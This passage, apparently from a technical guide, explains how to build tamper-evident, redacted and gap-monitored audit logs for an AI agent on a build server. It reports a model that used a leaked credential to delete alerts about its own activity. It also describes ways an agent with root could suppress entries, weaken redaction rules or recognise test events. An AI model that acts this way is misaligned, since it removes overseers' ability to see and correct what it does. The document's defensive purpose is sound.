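
The root depends on all four entries. To prove that the deployment, entry 3, is in the log, the custodian supplies the entry along with an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes d and P. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the root. This proof needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. The day's log has 576,000 entries, which is between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰, so a proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

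A consistency proof shows that the custodian has only added entries since an earlier root. Suppose the auditor recorded the root, P, when the log had two entries. The log now has four, and the custodian supplies Q. The auditor computes H(P ‖ Q) and compares it with the new root. If the custodian had changed the failed test in entry 2, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to P, and the custodian could not find a value of Q that gave a match. For the full day's log, this proof also takes about 20 hashes.

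Certificate Transparency applies the same idea to public logs of the certificates that identify websites. RFC 9162, the experimental specification of Certificate Transparency version 2, defines both kinds of proof.

The design is fast enough for the build server. In their presentation slides, Crosby and Wallach report that it handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second, so hardware from 2009 could have served over 80 such servers. They also stress that somebody has to do the auditing. If nobody ever asks for a proof, a custodian can change an entry without being detected.

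### Witnesses

A dishonest custodian can also keep two logs, showing the operator one that includes the failed test and the auditor one in which every test passed. Each log has its own root and passes every inclusion and consistency check. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested forks of this kind at ten positions, and neither their hash chain nor their Merkle tree detected any.

The two readers would discover the fork if they compared roots, but they may never communicate. An independent party called a witness can do the comparison for them. The custodian sends each new root to the witness, which signs it only if the custodian proves that it is consistent with the previous root. Readers accept only roots that the witness has signed. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting histories, so the custodian can get a signature for only one of the logs.

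A witness doesn't need to see the entries. If the custodian sends one root a minute, the roots for the eight-hour day come to about 15 kilobytes, plus the proofs. A customer, an auditing firm or a university could serve as a witness for very little money and without access to anybody's private data.

A custodian might find a dishonest witness, so readers can require signatures from several witnesses. Requiring two signatures out of three is not enough if one witness is dishonest, because the custodian can have one version of the log signed by the dishonest witness and one honest witness, and a conflicting version signed by the dishonest witness and the other honest one. In general, if readers require k signatures from n witnesses, two conflicting logs must share at least 2k − n signers, and this number has to be larger than the number of dishonest witnesses. Requiring three signatures out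 of four protects against one dishonest witness, and the system still works if one witness is offline.

### When a public ledger helps

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain as the outside party. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can easily rewrite it. Their recorder groups events into epochs of 100 and builds a Merkle tree for each. It then links each tree's root M(t) to the previous epoch's result:

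R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

The recorder posts only R(t) and a reference to the previous epoch on the blockchain. In tests, the system detected every fork, edit, deletion and reordering and raised no false alarms. The tests were single runs on artificial logs, and the researchers note that detecting that the end of a log has been cut off requires a copy on another machine.

The recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain JSON logging. The increase is about 27 microseconds, although the paper describes the full 48 as added delay. The median also excludes the slowest step, closing an epoch and signing its root, which took around 30 milliseconds once every 100 events. On the build server, recording and signing together would take roughly three and a half minutes of computing over the eight-hour day, or less than 1 per cent. Most of the measurements used artificial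 workloads. The test on real coding agents covered only 38 events, although the overall pattern was similar.

The fees depend on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated them from the computation they measured on a test network. By their figures, the build server's 5,760 daily epochs would cost about $13 a day on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and nearly $40,000 a day on Ethereum itself. These estimates are rough because fees vary a great deal.

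Most organisations would gain little from using a blockchain instead of an ordinary witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They think two parties who have already agreed on an auditor may find it cheaper and simpler to use a transparency log or a timestamping authority, which signs a statement that a hash existed at a certain time. They see a case for a blockchain when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone neutral.

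The July attack on Hugging Face is a dispute of roughly this kind, since the two companies had no reason to choose a witness for OpenAI's test logs beforehand. If OpenAI had published its roots, Hugging Face could later have checked that the logs it received were the ones OpenAI had committed to at the time. But a well-known witness with a public signing key might have worked just as well. The paper's claim that only the blockchain allows neutral verification applies only to the five configurations it tested, none of which used a witness, a signed digest or a timestamping authority.

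With a blockchain, the operator has to publish in advance which account belongs to its recorder, or readers cannot tell whose roots to trust. The blockchain holds no log entries, so the operator can still lose the entries and proofs or refuse to hand them over. The operator could also delay posting a root while it decides what the log should contain, so somebody has to check that roots arrive on time, which is much of what a witness would have done.

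### Failed checks and false confidence

A failed check shows that the log is not as it should be, but not why. Sharif lists crashes, damaged storage and deliberate tampering as possible causes of a broken chain. But the draft requires the checking program to label any break as tampering, which will produce false accusations. An entry that a busy logger drops after tagging it also looks the same as a deleted one. Sharif requires keeping the broken log alongside any recovered copy, which gives an investigator a chance to distinguish these cases. Legitimate deletion of personal data can also make a check fail, unless the designer keeps the deletable fields outside the chain.

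A successful check is easier to misinterpret because people tend to read "verified" as "true". None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. The July transcripts with false entries would have passed every check, and the proofs might have made them more convincing.

These methods also cannot show that the log includes every event, because an unrecorded event leaves nothing to hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude this from their goals. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove to outsiders that a gateway runs an unmodified, published program, which would make it harder for an operator to switch recording off. Even then, the proof would cover only the actions that pass through the gateway, so an auditor would still need the deployment service's own record.

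## Removing credentials without destroying evidence

Write-once storage and hash chains preserve everything in a log, including any working credentials written to it. An organisation therefore has to remove credentials before making the log permanent, while keeping what an investigator will need. This is hard because a deployment token, which should be removed, and a package fingerprint, which should be kept, are both long strings of random-looking characters.

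### How credentials reach a log

The agent on the build server doesn't have to do anything unusual for a credential to end up in the log.

| Route | Example on the build server |
|---|---|
| Command line | The agent passes the token to a program as an option, and the kernel trace records the whole command |
| Environment dump | A failing script prints all its settings, including the token |
| Request header | The gateway records a request in full, with the header that carries the token |
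| Tool output | The agent opens a settings file, and the harness records the contents |
| Prompt | An engineer pastes a password into the agent's instructions |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, looked for such leaks in a sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. Skills are add-ons that combine written instructions with programs for an agent to run. The researchers found leaks in 520 skills, about 3 per cent. Careless development caused the leaks in 437 of these skills, which contained 1,371 separate faults. Debugging messages and similar output accounted for 73.5 per cent of the faults, and credentials in command lines, process settings or web addresses accounted for another 8 per cent.

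Typically, a developer prints a token to check that it works and forgets to remove the line. On the developer's own screen, the token might disappear when the window closes, but an agent's harness captures the output and passes it to the model. A harness that logs tool results also saves the token. Chen and colleagues measured exposure in the skills themselves, so their percentages describe how credentials reach the harness but not how many remain in stored audit logs.

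The model can also repeat a credential in its written reasoning, and AWS lists credentials in reasoning traces as a common mistake. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for keeping credentials away from the model entirely and describes one company's vault, which holds the credentials for an agent's calls. A gateway that holds the deployment token works in much the same way. Because the agent never receives the token, it cannot appear in the agent's prompts, reasoning or command lines, but the gateway must still keep it out of its own log.

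### Why a log makes a leak worse

A token in a file on the build server is exposed to anyone who can read files on that machine. Once the token is logged, copies may exist in the collector's buffer, the custodian's storage, the backups and the search index. Many more people can read these copies than can log in to the build server, possibly for years.

In March 2025, an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 software projects used in automated builds on GitHub. The altered version printed the build machines' secrets into the build logs. If a project's logs were public, anyone could read its credentials without breaking into log storage.

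A credential in a log may also give access to the logging system itself. If an entry contains the collector's key or a storage administrator's password, anyone who can read the log may also be able to change it, even if their own permissions don't allow it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a case in which the model, on a simulated network, used a credential left in a log to access the alert system and delete alerts about its own activity.

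Collectors are a likely source of such credentials because they need them to work. *Securing customer-owned telemetry planes* (Rabinovich, 2026), a guide from the monitoring company groundcover, cites a flaw in Fluentd, a widely used collector, that exposed database passwords and cloud credentials from its settings.

### Finding the credentials

| Method | How it works | What it misses | What it wrongly removes |
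|---|---|---|---|
| Approved fields | Records only the fields on a list | Credentials inside an approved free-text field | Useful fields that nobody listed |
| Exact matching | Compares the text with credentials the organisation has issued | Other organisations' credentials, and encoded or split copies | Very little |
| Patterns | Looks for known formats, such as a fixed prefix | Most passwords, and unfamiliar formats | Identifiers of the same shape |
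| Randomness tests | Flags strings whose characters look random | Passwords that people choose | Package fingerprints and commit identifiers |
| Trained classifiers | Judge a string partly by the words around it | Cases unlike their training data | File names, order numbers and other harmless text |

Recording only approved fields is the safest method for structured data. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a system that classifies every field of every type of action. It passes some fields on unchanged and reduces others to a less revealing form, such as keeping only the domain of an email address. It withholds the rest, including any field that nobody has classified, so forgetting to classify a field loses evidence but doesn't leak anything.

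Reducing a field can leave identifiers in it. An early version of Oswal's system, meant to strip identifiers from file paths, left "patient-record-778812" intact because it matched only identifiers that stood alone between slashes. Oswal fixed this by removing the last component of every path, and concludes that dropping a whole component is safer than trying to clean it.

On the build server, the log could record the service, version and package fingerprint of each deployment, but not the credential's value. Leaving out one field doesn't work for command lines, test results and other free text, because a token can appear anywhere in them. The OpenTelemetry Collector, a common open-source collector, has a redaction component that deletes any field not on its list of allowed fields, but Rabinovich notes that it does not cover the free-text body of an entry.

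Exact matching works well on free text for the deployment token, because the organisation issued it and knows its value. It would miss a password in a customer's database or an encoded copy of the token. The tj-actions attacker printed secrets in an encoded form, which a filter that matches the original characters would miss. The filter also needs a list of every live credential, which makes it an attractive target, but the list can hold keyed fingerprints instead of the credentials themselves.

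Patterns can catch credentials that the organisation did not issue. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested filters for text sent to language models and found that patterns caught every Amazon access key, private-key marker and bearer token (a credential that works for whoever presents it). They missed every password, because passwords have no fixed format.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a pattern scanner that removes credentials from records of agent runs. In each of ten runs, the scanner removed all 14 kinds of planted credential, but it also destroyed three of nine harmless values: a commit identifier, a file fingerprint and a run identifier. Only 14 of the 17 kinds of value it removed, or 82.4 per cent, were credentials.

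Seyedkazemi Ardebili then configured the scanner to ignore 40-character strings containing only hexadecimal digits (0–9 and a–f). Each character in a real key of this type can be any of 62, so the chance that all 40 are hexadecimal is (16/62)⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. After this and similar changes, the scanner destroyed none of the harmless values. But one company's older keys have the same format as run identifiers, and no pattern can distinguish them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili chose to keep the identifiers and let those keys through.

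Rules that consider neighbouring words make similar mistakes. *PerceptFence* (2026) tested a filter that removes sensitive text from a shared screen before an AI assistant receives it. The filter kept only 76.3 per cent of the harmless content on types of screen held back for testing. It removed "payments-db", the name of a stored secret, in all 50 cases, even though the name reveals nothing about the secret's value. An investigator would want that name in the log because it shows which secret the agent used. The developers wrote the test screens themselves, so the rate could be quite different on real ones.

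Randomness tests look for strings with high entropy, a measure of how evenly the characters vary:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each character's share of the string. Hexadecimal strings have at most 4 bits per character, and long strings of random letters and digits can approach 6. The weak password "billing2026" has about 2.9. A threshold of 3.5 would miss this password and remove most long hexadecimal fingerprints. Raising it to 4 would keep the fingerprints, but also every token written in hexadecimal.

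Trained classifiers can use context to recognise values that have no fixed format. When *LLM-Redactor* added Presidio, a tool that recognises names and other personal data, the share of people's names that leaked fell from 100 to 12.3 per cent, but employee numbers still leaked in 79.8 per cent of cases. Instructions in the log text may also influence the decisions of a classifier built on a general language model, a weakness that simpler filters lack.

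A sensible approach for the build server is to keep only approved fields in structured data, then use exact matching and patterns to find credentials in free text. Randomness tests and classifiers are better used to flag entries for a person to check, because removing everything they flag would destroy much of the evidence.

### How a good filter damages thousands of entries

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the build server's 576,000 daily events contain a credential. The filter detects 98 per cent of these events and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of clean ones.

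| | Filter removes something | Filter leaves the event alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a credential | 564 | 12 | 576 |
| Clean | About 2,880 | About 572,540 | 575,424 |

Only about 16 per cent of the redactions are correct, because clean events outnumber those containing credentials by about a thousand to one. Improving detection to 99.9 per cent would leave fewer than one credential exposed but barely change the share of redactions that are correct. For nine in ten to be correct, false alarms would have to fall to about 63 a day, or one in every 9,000 clean events.

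The 82.4 per cent in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's first test isn't comparable, because that test had more planted credentials than harmless values and included some chosen to be difficult. A filter's developer should report its false-alarm rate on ordinary logs so that organisations can work out how much evidence they would lose.

A false alarm usually removes only one value from an entry, but that value may be the most important one. Investigators need commit identifiers, package fingerprints and request identifiers to match entries from different systems, but filters tend to mistake them for credentials.

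A filter that doesn't recognise one type of password will miss it every time, so the 12 exposed events could contain the same password 12 times or 12 different ones. If the organisation runs the agent every day and keeps its logs for a year, about 4,200 entries with exposed credentials will accumulate. These entries are much less dangerous if most of the credentials expire within an hour.

### Where to redact

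| Place | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the program that writes the entry | The credential never enters the log | Every program needs its own filter, and an agent with root can change any on its machine |
| In a collector on the build server | One filter covers many programs | An agent with root can change this one too |
| On the custodian's machine, before storage | The agent cannot reach the filter or its rules | Unredacted entries wait in the build server's buffer and cross the network |
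| In storage | The custodian can search old entries again with better rules | The credential may already be in backups, and write-once storage will not remove it |

AWS advises companies to redact personal information before it reaches storage and considers this the only reliable point to do so. The same reasoning applies to credentials. Rabinovich prefers to redact in the collector or the next system along the path, and warns that if redaction waits until storage, secrets have already crossed the network in readable form. Encrypting the connection prevents outsiders from reading them on the way, but each system that decrypts the entries still has a copy.

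It is probably best to redact the build server's logs twice. Programs on the server should leave out known credential fields when they write an entry, which keeps most tokens out of the buffer. The custodian should then run a more thorough filter on its own machine before writing the entries to locked storage. The agent may be able to defeat the first filter, but it has no access to the second.

Filtering takes time, which lengthens the exposure window unless the custodian holds unredacted entries in temporary storage. Rabinovich puts the delay from a tool like Presidio at under 50 milliseconds. If every event took 50 milliseconds, one filter handling 20 events a second would have no spare capacity, so a short burst would create a queue. If the filter stopped, unredacted entries would pile up and somebody would have to decide whether the agent could continue.

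### Following a credential without seeing it

Replacing every credential with the word "REMOVED" destroys useful evidence, because an investigator can no longer tell whether two entries involved the same one. A keyed fingerprint preserves this connection:

f = HMAC(k, secret)

HMAC is a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function. The custodian keeps the key, k, and the filter replaces the credential with its fingerprint, f. A credential always produces the same fingerprint under the same key.

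Suppose the deployment token's fingerprint is 7d2e. The investigator finds 7d2e in the build server's entry at 11:36 and again in a different machine's entry at 14:10. This suggests that somebody copied the token. The investigator can search for other uses of it without handling a working credential.

A plain hash, H(secret), would also match the entries, but anyone who could read the log could test guesses against it. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in about a second. Many passwords are also easy to guess because people choose common ones. A long random token is safe from guessing even with a plain hash, but the filter often can't distinguish such tokens from weaker secrets. With HMAC, a reader who doesn't have k cannot test any guess.

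The key therefore needs as much protection as the credentials. Rabinovich reports that the OpenTelemetry Collector added HMAC options in February 2026. If the collector runs on the build server, however, an agent with root can read the key and start guessing the credentials. Computing the fingerprints on the custodian's machine is safer. The custodian must also keep old keys for as long as investigators may need to compare entries, because changing the key gives the same credential a new fingerprint.

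An organisation can give each credential it issues a public serial number and record that number, which is simpler than fingerprinting. Fingerprints are more useful for credentials that turn up unexpectedly, such as a customer's password in a test file.

### Erasing a field from a chained log

Removing a token from a log entry after the entry has been hashed into the chain looks the same as tampering. Redacting first avoids this because the chain then covers the redacted entry, so the redaction doesn't cause later checks to fail.

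Oswal objects that redacting a log before hashing it makes the hash commit to an altered record of what happened, and that an auditor cannot tell what the filter removed. Oswal's system therefore hashes the complete details of an action first, then decides which fields to disclose. An auditor who later obtains the full details can check them against the hash. The organisation can also change its disclosure rules without affecting old entries.

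That design has two weaknesses for an agent's log. First, software on the agent's side computes the hash and nobody else can check it at the time, so a compromised agent could submit a hash of details it did not use. Oswal acknowledges this and suggests a cryptographic proof that could one day partly fix it. Second, the hash includes no secret or random value, so someone could guess the details and test each guess against the hash. This would be hopeless for a long email, but it might be easy for a payment of a round amount to one of 500 known suppliers.

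A random value called a salt prevents such guesses. The following method would let the custodian erase a private field, such as the name of the engineer who approved a release.

1. For each private value v, the custodian's filter generates a random 32-byte salt, r.
2. It computes a commitment, c = H(r ‖ v), and puts c in the log entry in place of the value.
3. The hash chain covers the entry, including c.
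4. The custodian stores r and v separately, where it can delete them.

To show an auditor the engineer's name, the custodian supplies the salt r and the name v, and the auditor recomputes c. To erase the name, the custodian deletes both r and v. The chain still verifies because it never contained the name. If the custodian deleted only the name and kept the salt, someone with a staff list could try each engineer's name with the salt until one matched c.

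Several systems for agents use related methods. *Mandato* (2026) stores commitments to sensitive arguments so that a company can disclose the arguments later without keeping personal data in bulk. *aiAuthZ* (2026) encrypts an action's contents and stores them separately from the hashed record of the decision. After the retention period, it clears the encrypted contents, marks the entry as redacted and records the redaction in the chain, but the decision and its outcome remain provable.

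Destroying every copy of an encryption key can make data unreadable even when the encrypted text remains in write-once storage. *Right to History* (2026) proposes, as future work, encrypting entries with a separate key for each person or organisation and building the hashes from the encrypted text.

Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a key for its whole epoch. Deleting only the event's key is ineffective because anyone with the epoch key can compute the event's key again. The custodian must also destroy the epoch key, but this could make the other 99 events in the epoch unreadable unless the custodian has made separate arrangements for them.

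Credentials and personal data need different treatment. Credentials should be removed before the hash chain begins, because a keyed fingerprint keeps most of their value as evidence and a separate store of live credentials would be dangerous. A salted commitment suits information an investigator may need to read, such as a person's name or the text of a message.

### Keeping a sealed original

Irreversible removal also makes the filter's mistakes permanent. In the example, about 2,880 clean events a day would lose a value that nobody could restore. The alternative is to keep a sealed original, an encrypted copy of the full entry that people can open only under strict conditions.

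The filter can encrypt each original with a public key, which cannot decrypt the copy. The custodian splits the private key, d, between two people by giving one a random value s₁ and the other s₂ = d ⊕ s₁. Neither value alone reveals anything about the key, but together they give d = s₁ ⊕ s₂. One person could work for the custodian and the other for the legal department, and the system would record each time they opened an entry.

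| | Irreversible removal | Sealed original |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The evidence is lost | Two people can restore it |
| Correctly removed credential | It is gone from storage | An encrypted copy remains |
| Theft of both parts of the key | Reveals nothing more | Reveals every sealed entry |
| Legal demand for the full log | The organisation has only the redacted version | The organisation may have to open the originals |

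Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that NovaFabric's approvals require two different keys but cannot show that different people hold them. The organisation has to assign each key to a named person and make sure that no administrator can retrieve both from backups.

For the build server, the filter should irreversibly remove any credential it identifies by exact matching, which rarely produces false alarms. For less certain matches, it could keep sealed originals and delete them after 30 to 90 days, the period AWS suggests for logs used to investigate incidents. Most mistakes that affect an investigation should be discovered within that time, although an incident that goes unnoticed for several months would be harder to reconstruct.

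### Who controls the rules

An agent that can edit the redaction rules can destroy evidence without permission to delete anything. It could widen a rule until it removed the version number from every deployment, and the redacted entries would still pass the chain's checks as genuine. It could also narrow a rule so that people with access to the log could read credentials. The custodian should therefore control the rules as strictly as the collector's settings.

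Even with fixed rules, the agent influences the text that the filter examines, so the filter should never remove an entire event or change its sequence number, time, agent identity or tool name. It should replace each removed value with a marker containing the credential type, the rule responsible, the rule set version and the keyed fingerprint. Reviewers can then see a sudden rise in redactions from one agent.

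Administrators can also weaken the rules by accident. Oswal points out that refusing all unapproved actions doesn't prevent disclosure. If an administrator reclassifies email subject lines as safe to record, the system starts writing them to a permanent log, and nobody is alerted because no action is refused. Oswal proposes a limit on the agent's side that can only reduce what the system discloses. On the build server, a similar limit could stop a change to the central rules from exposing a credential field, but it shouldn't be able to hide the fields an investigator needs.

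Two copies of the rules can diverge, as happened in one of Oswal's own software libraries. The agent's side now sends a fingerprint of the rules it applied, and the server compares this with its own fingerprint and logs any difference.

Tests can give false assurance too. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew an earlier claim of perfect detection after finding that the two scenarios behind it contained no credentials to detect. Oswal had 49 checks that could never fail because, after a change to the software, they compared its output only with itself. The custodian should test each rule change against a fixed collection of fake credentials and harmless identifiers, and confirm that the test fails when somebody deliberately breaks a rule. Such tests are needed because filters can fail silently. Rabinovich reports that another OpenTelemetry component used for redaction ignores errors in its rules by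 default.

NovaFabric also produces a signed record of each redaction. An auditor can use it to confirm that the scanner reported removing something at a particular place, but not that the scanner found everything. The record therefore includes the rule version and the scope of the search, so a reader can judge what the scanner could have missed.

### Cancelling an exposed credential

Masking a credential in the log doesn't stop it from working. Somebody may have read it already, and copies may survive elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed credentials from 107 code repositories, the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of those repositories. Rabinovich cites a finding by the security company GitGuardian that 64 per cent of secrets leaked in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

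The organisation should cancel the credential first, then mask it and search for its fingerprint to find out whether anyone used it. Cancelling it leaves the evidence intact as long as the issuing service keeps its records. The custodian should record when the credential stopped working, because a successful use after that time would mean the cancellation had failed.

Cancelling is easier when each session has its own short-lived token, and most exposed tokens will then have expired before anybody finds them.

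### Retention and erasure under EU law

European law requires some organisations to keep logs and limits how long they may keep personal data. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These include some systems used in hiring, credit and policing, and AI safety components in some products. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

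These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that fixes billing software would not normally count as high-risk, so its operator may have no duty under the Act to keep its logs.

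The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, already applies to any personal data in those logs. It sets no maximum retention period, but an organisation may keep the data only as long as it needs them for the purpose they serve. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, though it may refuse in some cases, including when the law requires it to keep them. *Right to History* suggests that the AI Act's logging requirement may provide a legal basis for refusing such a request. That argument is strongest for the six-month minimum and for events the Act requires a system to record. It gives little support for a seven-year retention period for every customer record that appeared in a test.

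Destroying a key may not legally count as erasure. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method does, and they note that this may depend on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can still be linked to a person. For example, a log that keeps an engineer's account name beside an erased message may still contain personal data.

A custodian can reduce the conflict by setting a different retention period for each part of an entry. The time, action, result and commitments could stay in locked storage for years, while the full messages and test output expire after a few months. The custodian has to choose these periods before locking anything in compliance mode.

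## Detecting when logging stops or loses events

If no deployment entries arrive from the build server for an hour, the stored log doesn't show whether the agent published nothing or published something that wasn't logged.

Silence is more suspicious when the custodian expects more events. The build server normally produces 20 events a second, so five seconds without any almost certainly means a fault. But if the agent publishes ten releases at random times during its eight-hour day, or 1.25 an hour on average, the chance of an hour with no release is e^−1.25, or about 29 per cent. The silence would have to last about five and a half hours before its probability fell to one in a thousand. The custodian therefore needs other ways to detect missing entries that are rare but important.

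### How Microsoft lost a month of security logs

In September 2024, Microsoft took about three days to notice that it was losing cloud customers' security logs. The fault began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September and Microsoft detected it on 5 September, according to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*.

According to a longer extract from the review in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month*, Microsoft had changed its log-collection service to deal with a limit in it, and the change triggered a bug in the collectors that upload log data. When the service told a collector that was still sending data to switch upload addresses several times in quick succession, the collector's sending threads gradually deadlocked, each waiting for another and none able to continue.

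The rest of the collector kept gathering events and saving them in a local cache. Restarting the collector cleared the deadlock and uploaded whatever the cache held. But the cache had a fixed size. If it filled up before a restart, the collector overwrote the oldest entries, and Microsoft could not recover them.

A heartbeat is a message that a component sends at fixed intervals, so its absence shows that the component has stopped. In this case, a heartbeat would have stopped only if it used the blocked sending threads. Heartbeats should therefore take the same route as the log entries.

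Microsoft continued to lose logs after it detected the fault. Its engineers took another two weeks to introduce an only partly effective workaround, which was to restart the collectors or their servers periodically. According to the dates in Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security*, the gaps in Azure Virtual Desktop's logs began on 14 September, nine days after Microsoft detected the problem. Gaps in the alerts from Sentinel, Microsoft's security-monitoring service, continued until 3 October.

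The bug did not affect the uptime of any service, according to a Microsoft notice quoted by Business Insider, so customers had little reason to suspect anything. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had informed all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of two that had lost data and had not heard from the company.

Azure Trusted Signing, a service for signing software, logged too few signatures and therefore charged customers too little. A customer that counted its own signing requests could have detected the missing log entries by comparing its count with its bill.

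### What each signal can catch

The table lists eight signals that a custodian can monitor. The last column applies each signal to the same fault on the build server. In this fault, an engineer adds a filter to the collector to remove noisy messages, but the filter also discards every deployment entry.

| Signal | What it can catch | What happens when the filter discards deployments |
|---|---|---|
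| Heartbeat | The collector, its machine or its connection stops | Heartbeats continue normally |
| Sequence gap | Entries disappear after receiving a number | A gap appears only if entries receive their numbers before the filter |
| Delivery delay | The network slows down or a buffer is filling | The remaining entries arrive on time |
| Count of dropped events | An overloaded collector discards entries | The collector may not count entries that its settings told it to discard |
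| Fall in volume | Many entries disappear at once | Ten missing entries reduce the day's volume by less than 0.002 per cent |
| Count comparison | One of two separately made records is incomplete | The deployment service has ten releases and the log has none |
| Test event | Entries of the tested type do not reach storage or raise an alert | The test deployment never reaches storage |
| Configuration alert | Somebody changes a filter, a destination or a list of recipients | The custodian learns of the new filter, but has to recognise its effect |

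Heartbeats are popular because they are simple, but they don't reveal when a filter is discarding the most important entries, because the collector is still running as configured. Numbering entries at capture, before any filter, takes little effort and makes many of these losses visible as gaps in the sequence. The custodian can then keep a list of the types of entry that the filter is allowed to discard and have the collector report how many of each it removed.

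Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, had a similar fault. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), it failed to log certain administrative actions on agents from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These actions concerned sharing, authentication, publication and logging itself. Microsoft rated the problem "important" and had repaired it by 5 October. Logging of two of the four types of action then became unreliable again, and remained so in March 2026. A single test just after the repair would have missed these later failures, so a custodian should keep testing.

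Products can also keep doing their visible work after they stop reporting. Trend Micro described a fault that stopped its endpoint software from sending security telemetry while its real-time protection modules kept working. Rebooting did not fix the fault, and the software did not send the missing telemetry afterwards. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) reports that one of the tasks delivering Microsoft 365 telemetry to its monitoring service failed for 56.5 hours in January. Microsoft's built-in alerts continued, so customers who received them might have assumed that all their monitoring was working.

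Delayed events can look lost at first. During a network fault at Microsoft in August 2025, Datadog told customers in *Periodic network interruption communicating with multiple Azure regions* (2025) that buffering should prevent a noticeable impact but that late data might cause false alerts. The custodian should therefore mark a silent period as unresolved until the connection returns, then check whether the buffer has supplied every missing sequence number.

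### Comparing counts

Comparing counts from two independent sources can reveal lost events even when neither source has a visible gap. Every evening, the custodian could compare the number of releases in the log with the number in the deployment service's record, and the number of gateway requests with the number of calls in the harness log. An auditor can cross-check one action by hand in the same way, but software can check every action.

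Comparing two totals can miss lost entries, because some systems deliver the same entry more than once. Splunk, whose software collects and searches logs, warns that Microsoft's interface for Office 365 activity logs does this. If the log lost three of ten releases and received three of the others twice, both totals would be ten. The custodian should instead compare lists of unique request numbers, and allow for entries near midnight that the two systems assign to different days.

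*New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions*, an article on a Telkom University website, describes a Microsoft notice that sign-in events did not reach the company's Defender for Cloud Apps product for nine months, from 17 February to 17 November 2025. The site appears to have republished the article from elsewhere, so the details need confirmation. If they are right, an affected company could have found the problem by comparing one day's sign-ins in Defender with those in Entra, the Microsoft service that handles them.

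### How long detection takes

Suppose the collector sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds and the custodian's system raises an alert when it misses three in a row. If the collector fails immediately after sending a heartbeat, the next three are due 30, 60 and 90 seconds later, so detection takes 90 seconds. If it fails immediately before sending one, the third missed heartbeat is due only 60 seconds later. In general, for an interval T and an alert at the m-th miss:

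(m − 1) × T ≤ detection time ≤ m × T

At 20 events a second, the build server generates between 1,200 and 1,800 events before the alert. If capture has stopped, none of them are in the log.

Sending heartbeats more often, or raising an alarm after fewer misses, speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. The table assumes an eight-hour day in which 1 per cent of heartbeats go missing at random even though the collector is working.

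| Interval | Misses before an alert | Detection time | Events before the alert | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 | 60–90 seconds | 1,200–1,800 | About 0.001 |
| 30 seconds | 1 | 0–30 seconds | 0–600 | About 10 |
| 5 seconds | 3 | 10–15 seconds | 200–300 | About 0.006 |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 0–5 seconds | 0–100 | About 58 |

Real heartbeats rarely go missing at random, because a network fault or a restart delays several in a row. If the connection drops for 20 seconds once a day, a five-second interval with three misses raises a false alarm every day, rather than every six months or so as calculated from these figures. The 30-second setting raises none. People soon learn to ignore an alert that is usually wrong, so the faster setting could delay the response to a real failure.

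An organisation can avoid some of this by using two thresholds. After 15 seconds of silence, the gateway could automatically hold new deployments, since a false alarm would do little harm. The system would alert a person only after 90 seconds. For the most dangerous actions, the gateway can wait for the custodian to acknowledge the log entry before allowing each one, as in the earlier deployment example, so that none goes ahead unlogged before anyone detects a failure.

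### Sending test events through the pipeline

A test event is a known, harmless event that a custodian injects at the source to check that it arrives in storage and raises the expected alert. A custodian could test the deployment entries on the build server as follows.

1. At a random time each hour, the custodian starts a test program on the build server. The program asks the gateway to deploy an empty package to a dummy service.
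2. The custodian records the request number in a list that the agent cannot read.
3. A checking program searches storage for that number for up to a minute. It also checks that the version, the package fingerprint and the agent identity have survived redaction.
4. The alerting system should raise its usual alert for an unapproved deployment. Software confirms most of these alerts, but once a day a person has to confirm that one has reached them.
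5. If the entry or the alert is missing, the custodian receives a warning by a separate route.

This would expose the faulty filter within about an hour, by which time about one real release, on average, would have gone unrecorded. Investigators can later use the list of request numbers to exclude the tests. Testing each of forty event types once an hour would add only 320 tests to the day's 576,000 events.

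A successful test shows only that the test event arrived. The agent has root on the build server, so it might recognise the test program and let its events through while suppressing others. Test events are therefore better for detecting accidental loss than deliberate suppression, and the custodian still needs to compare the log with the deployment service's record.

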